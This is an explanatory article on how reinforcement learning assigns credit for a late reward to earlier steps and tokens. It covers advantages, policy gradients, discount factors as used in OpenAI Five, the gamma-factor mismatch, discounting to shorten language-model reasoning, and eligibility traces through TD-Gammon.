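# How reinforcement learning assigns credit to earlier steps and tokens: discounting, eligibility traces and per-token advantages

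## How a late reward becomes credit for earlier steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act on an environment and occasionally giving it a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Often the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. A chess program is rewarded for a win only at the end of the game. A language model practising mathematics may write thousands of words before a checker compares its answer with the right one. The credit assignment problem is deciding how much of that late reward should go to each earlier step.

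Whatever rule the trainer picks applies to every step, including the useless ones. This is difficult with a language model's deliberation, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Part of that text may produce the answer and part may only come before it, but both receive the same final reward.

### Where the problem comes from

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but that one result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth. He thought this worked only in machines whose parts were nearly independent of one another, and that such machines were poor problem solvers. His example was a system, built by a researcher named Friedberg, that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple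 simulated computer. Each time a program succeeded, its individual instructions became more likely to appear again. The system learned a few trivial tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind guessing would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because a program depends on groups of instructions working together and a system learns very little when single instructions are rewarded.

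He preferred methods that learn something from the middle of the game, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers program. At each move, the program compared its direct evaluation of the position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and it learned from the difference without waiting for the result of the game.

Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), studied how to assign credit over time. It explored a system that had already learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, where the only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart ran out of track. One component of the system chose the movements. A second used the rare failure signal to learn a running evaluation, which gave the first component something to learn from at every moment. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton,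 1988) turned the second component into a general method. This method learns from the difference between successive predictions, whereas conventional methods learn from the difference between a prediction and the final outcome.

"Temporal" distinguishes this problem from a structural one, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as assigning credit or blame to the individual parameters of a neural network. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training such networks, handles the structural problem by computing how each parameter affected the probability of an action. It doesn't determine whether that action should become more probable. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen later restatements of Minsky's question and find that researchers informally agree that credit is the influence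 of an action on an outcome, but have rarely discussed its exact mathematical definition.

### State, value and advantage

At each step the agent is in a state $s$, the situation it has to act on, and picks an action $a$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes those probabilities.

The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onward:

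$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$, delay does not reduce a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards.

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return to expect if the current policy carries on from there. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and then carries on with the same policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

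$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose a model reaches a point in a proof where it uses one of two methods, each half the time. The first method leads to a correct answer in 80% of cases and the second in 20%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value at that point is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. The advantages in a state always sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, because the value is the average of the actions' expected returns with the same weights.

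An action that makes no difference to the outcome has an advantage of zero, even if a reward follows. Pignatelli and colleagues use a toy problem in which the agent makes several choices on the way to a square that gives a reward of 1, but the first choice alone determines whether it gets there. The later moves on the winning path are closer to the reward than the first, but their advantage is zero.

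In practice, the true values are unknown and must be estimated. A critic, which is a second learned model, can estimate them, or the trainer can sample many attempts and average the results. The simplest estimate of an advantage is the return that followed the action minus a baseline, which represents the return that was expected anyway. The estimated value of the state is a natural baseline.

### What the policy gradient does to a sampled action

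Policy gradient methods move the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. With $\gamma = 1$ that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything the policy might do, and $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage of the action at step $t$. The formula is exact if that estimate is right on average.

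The policy-gradient update for a single action multiplies two factors. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of the action the agent took, whether that action was good or bad. The number $\hat{A}_t$ sets whether the parameters move along that direction or against it, and how far. A positive value makes the action more likely the next time the agent is in that state, a negative value makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Only $\hat{A}_t$ reflects how good the action was, so credit rules differ in how they calculate it.

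In a state with only two possible actions, a policy picks the first with probability 0.2. Suppose it picks that action and the advantage estimate is +0.5. The network computes the probabilities from a score for each action. If the scores could be adjusted directly, the update would raise the chosen action's score by the step size times 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) and lower the other score by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the first action's probability would rise from 0.2 to about 0.213. With an advantage estimate of −0.5 instead, it would fall to about 0.188.

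Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ leaves the average update as it was, provided the baseline depends on the state and not on the action. Weighted by the probabilities of the actions, the baseline's contributions add up to

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline's only job is to cut the noise.

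### A model's response as a chain of actions

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. A complete response sampled this way is a rollout. In training on problems with checkable answers, the reward is usually terminal, meaning it comes once, after the last token, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

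A response to an easy school problem runs to about 500 tokens. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per response, so a single reward of 1 or 0 is the only feedback on about 23,000 actions. When the model works as an agent, taking many turns with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, each reward covers even more actions. Zhang cites one software-engineering set-up where the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

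It is easy to test whether a token mattered in a text-only response, because one can go back to the text just before it and sample again. Zhang uses this idea to define credit as the difference in expected reward between the actual step and a substitute, when both branches start from the same state and then follow the same procedure. If the model's own policy supplies the substitute and also writes the rest, this difference is the advantage.

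Agents often lack that option, because the true state includes files, web pages and other hidden conditions that the transcript may not show. In Zhang's small example of the danger, a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions the agent takes, the visible text is always the same, and the reward is always 1. The records would be identical whether the first action were better than the second by half a point on average or worse by half a point, so no method that uses only the text, the action and the reward could tell the two cases apart.

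### One update and the average update

A single update can affect a token quite differently from training over many rollouts. Suppose that at some point a model writes "therefore" 30% of the time and "so" the other 70%, and the answer is right half the time either way. The trainer estimates the advantage as the reward minus a baseline of 0.5. There are four possible rollouts, because either word can be followed by a right or a wrong answer.

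| Word the model wrote | Answer | How often | Push on the score of "therefore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| therefore | right | 15% | +0.35 |
| therefore | wrong | 15% | −0.35 |
| so | right | 35% | −0.15 |
| so | wrong | 35% | +0.15 |

Each of these rollouts changes the probability of a word that has no effect on the reward. When a right answer contains "therefore", the update makes "therefore" more likely, as though the word had caused the reward. Weighted by how often they occur, the four updates sum to exactly zero. They would also sum to zero without the baseline, but their variance would be twice as high.

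Demski's Alignment Forum essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains the policy gradient roughly as follows. The learner need not match rewards to the actions that caused them. It can credit each reward to every action that came before it, including bad ones, and good actions will still get more credit in expectation, though the estimate is much noisier. Demski compares this to a company that has earned 100,000 in a quarter and cannot tell whether its chief executive deserves the credit. It pays the executive a fraction of the sum anyway, and the incentive is right on average.

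Real training averages over a finite number of rollouts, so the pushes on a useless token don't cancel exactly. The leftover noise in an average of $N$ independent rollouts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the data halves it. Chance can therefore make a harmless habit more or less common for a while, but it favors neither direction. Demski also suspects that the cancelling depends on getting into the same situation repeatedly, and a language model almost never generates the same 400 tokens of reasoning twice. I think this matters less than he fears, because the expected push on a useless token is zero at every point in every text. The pushes on the network's shared parameters therefore still have a mean of zero when the texts all differ.

 

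More rollouts don't correct a consistent error in the advantage estimates. If a critic overrates confident-sounding text, for example, averaging over more rollouts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong update. Discounting, eligibility traces (fading records of past actions) and giving a whole response one advantage can each change the update a token gets from a single rollout, and some of them also change the average update.

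### A response of 1,000 tokens

We can compare rules on the same numbers using a made-up response of 1,000 tokens, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discounting. At tokens 101 to 150, the model remarks on how the answer will be graded, which does not change its chance of success. The value is 0.5 until token 400, a key insight that raises it to 0.9, where it stays. The answer is correct, and the reward of 1 arrives at token 1,000.

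A value of 0.5 before the insight already includes the chance that the model will find it. If the model writes that token half the time and then has a 0.9 chance of success, its chance of success after the other tokens must average 0.1, since (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5.

The temporal-difference (TD) error measures such changes. It equals the reward just received plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

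$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It is positive when the expected outcome is better than it was one token earlier. With $\gamma = 1$ and a value of zero after the response ends, the example gives the following.

| Tokens | What the model writes | Value before the token | TD error at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | working | 0.5 | 0 |
| 101–150 | remark on grading | 0.5 | 0 |
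| 151–399 | working | 0.5 | 0 |
| 400 | key insight | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| 401–999 | rest of the solution | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | last token; the reward arrives | 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 0.9 = +0.1 |

The two errors that differ from zero add up to 0.5, which is the reward minus the starting value. This is no accident of the numbers. In the sum, each state's value appears once with a plus sign, as the next state, and once with a minus sign, as the current state, so that everything between the two ends cancels:

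$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000} \delta_t = R - V(s_1) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

If the same text had ended in a wrong answer, the last TD error would have been 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 and the TD errors would have summed to −0.5, which is again the reward minus the starting value.

The identity holds even when the critic's values are wrong, so its mistakes in the middle of a response change where the TD errors fall but not their sum. A critic might take the remark on grading for a good sign, raise its estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 at token 150 and keep it there until the insight. The TD errors would then be +0.1 at token 150, +0.3 at token 400 and +0.1 at token 1,000. They still sum to 0.5, but 0.1 of that now falls on a passage that contributed nothing.

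The true advantage of every token in the remark is zero, so a rule that follows the policy gradient on average will neither encourage nor discourage such remarks in the long run, though it may do either after this one success. The effect of a single success depends on the TD errors and on how far, if at all, the rule passes each error back to earlier tokens. The remark ends 250 tokens before the +0.4 error and 850 tokens before the +0.1 error.

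## The discount factor in OpenAI Five

The discount factor is the simplest way to handle a long gap between an action and its reward. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019, is a useful case because one game took about 20,000 steps and OpenAI published the discount factors it chose.

### Twenty thousand steps per game

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the central building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five played all five heroes on a team and chose an action for each of them on every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds. A typical 45-minute game therefore took about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The system learned by playing mostly against itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it beat the reigning world champions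 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

The reward for OpenAI Five included winning but consisted mostly of statistics that human players track, such as net worth, kills and deaths (OpenAI, 2018). The researchers had tried training an earlier one-against-one bot with a reward based only on winning or losing. Training was about ten times slower, and the bot reached the level of semi-professional players, below OpenAI's best one-against-one bot.

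With these extra rewards, many actions earn something within seconds, but others bring their benefit much later. For example, heroes who group up to attack towers give up gold they could have collected right away, and the map control their team gains helps it minutes later. The discount factor sets how much that later benefit counts.

### Effective horizon and half-life

Two numbers make $\gamma$ easier to read. The effective horizon is the sum

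$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the return if every step from now on pays a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.998$ it is 500, so an endless stream of rewards is worth as much as 500 undiscounted steps. The horizon is not a cut-off, and a reward exactly one horizon away still counts for about 37% of its size.

The half-life is the delay after which a reward counts half:

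$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying either number by 0.133 seconds converts it to game time. The last column of the table gives the fraction of a reward at the end of a 20,000-step game that would count toward the first action's return.

| γ | Where OpenAI used it | Effective horizon | Half-life | Left after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | start of the 2018 run | 500 steps, 67 seconds | 346 steps, 46 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
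| 0.9993 | base agent of the horizon experiment | about 3 minutes | about 2 minutes | less than a millionth |
| 0.9997 | end of the 2018 run | 3,333 steps, 7.4 minutes | 2,310 steps, 5 minutes | 0.0025 |

OpenAI's 2018 post gives half-lives and the 2019 paper gives horizons, so the published figures can't be compared directly. For example, a half-life of five minutes and a horizon of 7.4 minutes correspond to the same $\gamma$.

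During the training run that the 2018 post describes, OpenAI raised $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997. The resulting horizon was far longer than usual. According to the post, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the policy gradient method behind OpenAI Five, was half a second. OpenAI's researchers had expected such long horizons to need fundamentally new methods.

### What the horizon experiment found

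To test the effect of $\gamma$, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Agents that continued with a longer horizon won more often against the original agent. The gains shrank as the horizon grew, but they lasted up to the longest settings tried, 6 to 12 minutes ($\gamma$ of roughly 0.9996 to 0.9998). Berner and colleagues conclude that the training could assign credit accurately over long periods.

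The win rates support the claim that counting later rewards made the agent better, but they don't show that the right actions received the credit. OpenAI's machines sent games to the trainer in pieces of 256 steps, about 34 seconds each, so a reward that came minutes after an action could affect that action's credit only through the critic's estimate of future rewards. The trainer combined TD errors with generalized advantage estimation, which favored errors within the next 20 steps or so. Changing $\gamma$ changed the quantity the critic had to predict. When the agent gave up gold for map control, the credit for that choice depended on whether the critic's estimate already reflected the value of map control.

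### Part of the goal, or a way to reduce noise

A discount factor can be part of the goal. Money next year may be worth less than money today, and a designer may want an agent to ignore distant consequences, as in the safety method MONA, which cuts the horizon to a single step. OpenAI had no such reason to discount. Berner and colleagues state the goal as the highest probability of winning, whenever the win comes, but with $\gamma = 0.9997$, a win now counts about 29 times as much as a win 25 minutes later.

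The OpenAI Five team used discounting to make learning easier. Suppose that the reward at every step carried independent random noise of the same variance. Without discounting, the noise in the first action's return would have 20,000 times the variance of the noise in one reward. With $\gamma = 0.9997$, the factor is $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 1,700. But discounting also introduces a bias, because the agent learns to value early rewards more than its designers do.

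Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether discounting helps when success is measured by the undiscounted return. They trained simulated robots with PPO in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The best discount factor was always below 1, and $\gamma = 1$ usually made the result worse. Noise was only part of the reason. Giving the critic extra samples of the next state should have reduced noise, but with $\gamma = 1$ it sharply lowered performance in four of six tasks, while with $\gamma = 0.99$ it did little harm. They infer that a neural network has more trouble learning good values over a long horizon.

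### The factor that trainers leave out

The policy gradient formula in the previous section used $\gamma = 1$. If the goal is the discounted return from the first step, the formula gains a factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor is $\gamma^t$ when steps are counted from 0. It appears because $\hat{A}_t$ discounts rewards by their delay from step $t$, while the goal discounts them by their delay from the start of the game. An action halfway through a game affects only rewards far from the start, so it has less effect on the discounted goal.

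Almost everyone keeps the discounting inside $\hat{A}_t$ but drops the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ from the update. In a 20,000-step game with $\gamma = 0.9997$, that factor would multiply the update for the last action by 0.0025, and the agent would barely learn from the end of the game.

Thomas (2014) showed in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* that several popular algorithms did not compute the gradient their designers claimed. He derived corrected versions and argued that the uncorrected ones are better suited to maximizing the average reward per step. Whether the shortened update was the exact gradient of some other goal remained open.

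Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in general it isn't the gradient of anything. Their example has two choices. The agent must choose correctly in the first state to reach the second, and must choose correctly there to earn a reward of 1. If the probabilities of the correct choices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agent succeeds with probability $p_1 p_2$, so the choices matter equally. Each probability depends on its own parameter, and without the factor the updates to the two parameters are

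$$F_1 = \gamma \, p_1(1-p_1)\, p_2 \qquad F_2 = p_1 \, p_2(1-p_2)$$

The first choice gets $\gamma$ times as much credit as the second because it comes one step earlier. In the gradient of any smooth function, the first component changes with the second parameter at the same rate as the second component changes with the first parameter. Here the two rates differ by a factor of $\gamma$, so no function has this update as its gradient. Keeping the factor would also multiply $F_2$ by $\gamma$ and make the two rates equal.

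A second example from Nota and Thomas shows that the error can lead training to the worst possible policy. One parameter sets the agent's behavior in every state. Option A gives rewards of +1 at the first step, −2 at the second and +100 later, and option B gives the opposite amounts. Always choosing A therefore gives a total of 99, and always choosing B gives −99. With $\gamma = 0$, the update in each state uses only the next reward. The first state's update favors A and the second's favors B twice as strongly, so training ends with an agent that always chooses B. This policy is the worst by total reward and also by the first reward alone, which is the only reward that counts in the objective with $\gamma = 0$. The missing factor would have set the second state's update to zero. Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for $\gamma = 0.99$ or higher if the task is long enough.

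Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight left out the factor, and only one of their papers acknowledged it. Nota and Thomas's theorem covers the plain average update with exact advantages, so it doesn't directly describe PPO, which adds other modifications. They accept that methods without the factor work well in practice, and leave the reason as an open question.

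*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) treats the usual update as an approximation of the undiscounted gradient and shows that its error is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. If the trainer lowers the learning rate over time and shrinks $1-\gamma$ at least in proportion, the method regains the standard guarantees for the undiscounted goal. Four years earlier, OpenAI had already raised $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997. But the constant in Nota's bound grows with the number of states and the largest possible return, so the bound doesn't establish whether 0.9997 is close enough to 1.

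Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where restoring the factor helps and found one in tasks whose rewards change sign partway through, where what the agent learns from late steps is wrong for early ones. In other tasks, they think leaving the factor out may help the network learn useful features from late steps. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that restoring the factor can do worse than leaving it out, and proposes a different correction that lets the trainer keep sampling states in the usual way.

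### A discount of 0.99 on the 1,000-token response

With $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, the half-life is 69 tokens. Token $t$ in the example has a return of $0.99^{1000-t}$. We can also calculate the discounted TD errors if we assume that every response to this prompt is 1,000 tokens long, so that only the chance of success changes from token to token.

| Token | What the model writes | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.99 | TD error, γ = 1 | TD error, γ = 0.99 |
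|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | remark on grading | 1 | 0.00014 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | key insight | 1 | 0.0024 | +0.4 | +0.00096 |
| 900 | rest of the solution | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | last token | 1 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

By return alone, the last token gets about 400 times as much credit as the insight, and the remark gets less than either. The remark's return is small only because it comes early. If the model had made the same remark at token 900, the remark would have received 150 times as much credit as the insight. With a perfect critic, the remark's TD error is zero, as it was without discounting. The insight's TD error, which was four times the last token's without discounting, is now about a hundredth of it.

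This preference for late tokens comes from dropping $\gamma^{t-1}$. With the factor restored, token $t$ gets credit of $0.99^{t-1} \times 0.99^{1000-t} = 0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004, whatever its position. The exact gradient of the discounted objective therefore gives all tokens in a response equal weight, and discounting only makes a long response worth less than a short one.

Under either version, discounting penalizes longer reasoning once responses can differ in length. Suppose that $k$ more tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from $p$ to $q$. Writing them increases the expected discounted reward only if $q\gamma^k > p$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a model that would be right half the time without any reasoning should never reason for more than 69 tokens, even if doing so made it certain of the answer. Reasoning that doesn't help, such as the remark on grading, gets a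 negative advantage on average if the model could have left it out, but a discount factor of 0.99 would also discourage nearly all useful reasoning.

### Why language model training usually sets γ to 1

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma$ to 1. A response always ends, so the return is finite without discounting. Users also want a correct answer whether it took 500 tokens or 20,000. For the first token of a 23,000-token response to keep half of the reward, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.99997.

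Reducing noise is a weaker reason to discount when a response gets a single reward at the end. Dota 2 gave rewards throughout the game, and discounting helped OpenAI Five by screening out the noise in distant ones. With a single final reward, discounting shrinks the useful signal and the noise at each token by the same factor, so it mostly amounts to learning less from the early tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, the factor $\gamma^t$ that trainers leave out of the policy gradient also equals 1, so the mismatch between theory and practice disappears.

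The drawback is that the return does not favor a short response over a long one with the same answer, so the remark on grading does not lower the model's return.

### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) brought the discount factor back for this reason in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens in the response, not counting the final answer. Every token in the response then receives credit from the same reduced reward, as in the exact gradient above. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the models sometimes dropped formatting tags or zeros from the end of long numbers.

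Their theory explains why a mild discount need not reduce accuracy. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful responses have an average length of $L$, the discounted goal is approximately

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, accuracy dominates this expression and length only decides between equally accurate policies. How close it must be depends on the problem and the model. If $\gamma$ is too low, the best policy gives shorter, less accurate responses. Ayoub and colleagues lower $\gamma$ until training accuracy starts to fall. They also penalize large, rapid changes to the model, since otherwise it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

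They trained four models with and without the discount and tested them on mathematics problems. These are some of the results.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
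| Phi-4 | olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Phi-4's responses became 33% to 43% shorter across the four tests. Its accuracy gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two more correct answers, because the test has only 30 problems. Accuracy was unchanged on the other tests partly because Ayoub and colleagues reported, for each model and dataset, the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. In a separate test on a smaller model, lower values of $\gamma$ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

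This rule reduces the reward in the 1,000-token example from 1 to 0.905 if $\gamma = 0.9999$ and every token counts as reasoning. The same response without the 50-token remark would earn 0.909. Within this response, the remark gets the same credit as the insight, so training can discourage it only by comparing responses with and without such remarks. The two rewards differ by less than 0.005, while a right and a wrong answer differ by about 0.9, so training discourages useless passages only weakly, and the effect takes many samples to show.

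*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for discounting rather than a fixed penalty per token, because a penalty can teach a model to stop early instead of solving the problem. Ayoub and colleagues regard a small penalty as equivalent to discounting, but the two can differ on hard problems. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in 1,000 tokens and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.0001 per token subtracts 0.1 from an expected reward of 0.05, so the model does better by giving up at once. With $\gamma = 0.9999$ and no penalty, the expected return is about 0.045, so the attempt is still better than giving up.

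*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests training with a range of discount factors and pairing each with an instruction, such as "Work as quickly as possible" for heavy discounting, so that the user could choose how long the model reasons.

The most direct evidence of how discounting by position affects deliberation comes from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). The paper gives each kind of reward its own discount factor in the advantage formula. A low $\gamma$ worked better for a penalty on repeated text, because the repeated tokens are right next to the penalty. It hurt performance when applied to the reward for a correct answer, and the model switched between approaches more often and quickly dropped any that did not seem to lead straight to the answer.

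## Eligibility traces, from TD-Gammon to tasks with long-delayed rewards

A discount factor reduces the credit given to early steps by making late rewards worth less. An eligibility trace also reduces that credit, but without changing the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, a win after a long game still counts as a full win, and the trace only controls how far back each TD error is applied. The trace has one parameter, $\lambda$, which ranges from 0 to 1.

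### From one-step updates to the λ-return

Sutton introduced the method, TD(λ), in his 1988 paper on temporal differences. He imagined a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A TD learner then raises its forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

The simplest version, TD(0), moves the value of one state by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the TD error that follows it:

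$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\, \delta_t$$

This is slow when the reward comes late. Suppose a critic stored a separate value for every state. The +0.4 error at token 400 of the 1,000-token response would raise only the value of the text just before token 400. The value of the state one token earlier would change only in a later rollout that passed through the same text, and each state before that would need yet another such rollout.

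At the other extreme, the learner waits for the end and moves every state toward the return that followed it. In between are the n-step returns, which add up $n$ real rewards and use the critic's estimate for the rest:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The λ-return is a weighted average of all of them. If the episode's last step is $T$,

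$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda) \sum_{n=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{T-t} G_t$$

The weights add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step return counts, and with $\lambda = 1$ only the full return does. Researchers call this the forward view, because the learner needs the rewards that come after a state to compute the state's target.

### The same update from a fading record

The backward view needs only the past. The learner keeps a number $e(s)$ for each state, the eligibility trace. At every step it multiplies all the traces by $\gamma\lambda$ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then changes every value in proportion to the latest TD error and that state's trace:

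$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

We can check that the two views agree with a three-step episode. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the three states have values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and the episode ends with a reward of 1. The TD errors are −0.1, +0.4 and +0.2.

In the forward view, the first state has a one-step return of 0.4, a two-step return of 0.8 and a full return of 1. Weighting these by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 gives a λ-return of 0.65, which is 0.15 above the state's value. The second state has a λ-return of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which is 0.5 above its value. The third has a λ-return of 1, which is 0.2 above its value.

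The backward view reaches the same totals one error at a time.

| Step | TD error | Change to state 1 | Change to state 2 | Change to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 1 × −0.1 = −0.1 | | |
| 2 | +0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2 | 1 × 0.4 = +0.4 | |
| 3 | +0.2 | 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.05 | 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.1 | 1 × 0.2 = +0.2 |
| Total | | +0.15 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

All of these changes still have to be multiplied by $\alpha$. The agreement holds for any episode, because the λ-return from one state contains the λ-return from the next:

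$$G_t^\lambda - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \left( G_{t+1}^\lambda - V(s_{t+1}) \right)$$

Applying this repeatedly until the end of the episode gives

$$G_t^\lambda - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The two views match exactly if the learner holds the values fixed during the episode and applies the changes afterwards. If it changes the values at every step, the views differ slightly.

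The trace described above is an accumulating trace: when a state repeats within an episode, the second visit adds 1 to what remains of the first. A replacing trace resets to 1 instead. If an agent stays in the same state for three steps with $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, the accumulating trace of that state grows to 2.71, while the replacing trace stays at 1. The two traces are identical for a language model's response, because the state is the text so far, which gets longer with each token and so never repeats.

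Sutton gave a practical reason for making credit fade exponentially. Other weightings might suit particular problems, he wrote, but the learner can update an exponential one from the current step alone, without storing the whole episode. His argument doesn't imply that recent states are more likely to have caused the outcome.

### When a prediction is a better teacher than the outcome

Sutton argues for a λ below 1 because a result can depend on luck. In his example, a player reaches a new position in a board game, then a position that has led to a loss 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. A learner that uses only the result will rate the new position as good. TD(0) compares the new position with the bad one that followed and rates it as bad too, which is probably right, since the win came from later luck.

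He tested this on a random walk over seven squares. The walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal chance until it reaches either end, and the learner must predict the chance of ending on the right. The correct answers for the five inner squares are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went over each set until its predictions settled, the error was lowest at $\lambda = 0$ and highest at $\lambda = 1$. When it went over each set only once, $\lambda = 1$ was again the worst, but the best value was near 0.3 because TD(0) passes information back too slowly for a single pass.

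Sutton also described how TD methods can fail. Suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when it follows the new position. The critic's estimate for the bad position averages over both kinds of game, so a player who learns from it will undervalue the new position. This happens because the description of the bad position omits an earlier event that still affects the outcome.

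### TD-Gammon

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) applied TD(λ) to backgammon, a dice game in which two players race their pieces off the board. At the time, nobody had proved that the method would work with a multilayer neural network, or when the learner's own changing play generated the games.

Tesauro's program, later named TD-Gammon, used a network to estimate the chances of four outcomes from a board position: a normal win or a gammon, which counts double, for either side. It had no separate policy and chose each move by evaluating the position after every legal move and picking the move with the highest expected payoff. It played both sides, starting from random weights.

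After every move, the program changed its weights $w$ according to

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t) \sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\, \nabla_w Y_k$$

where $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at move $t$. At the end of the game, the actual result took the place of the next estimate. The sum is the eligibility trace, which here covers the network's weights instead of a list of states. The most recent position has weight 1, the one before it $\lambda$, the one before that $\lambda^2$.

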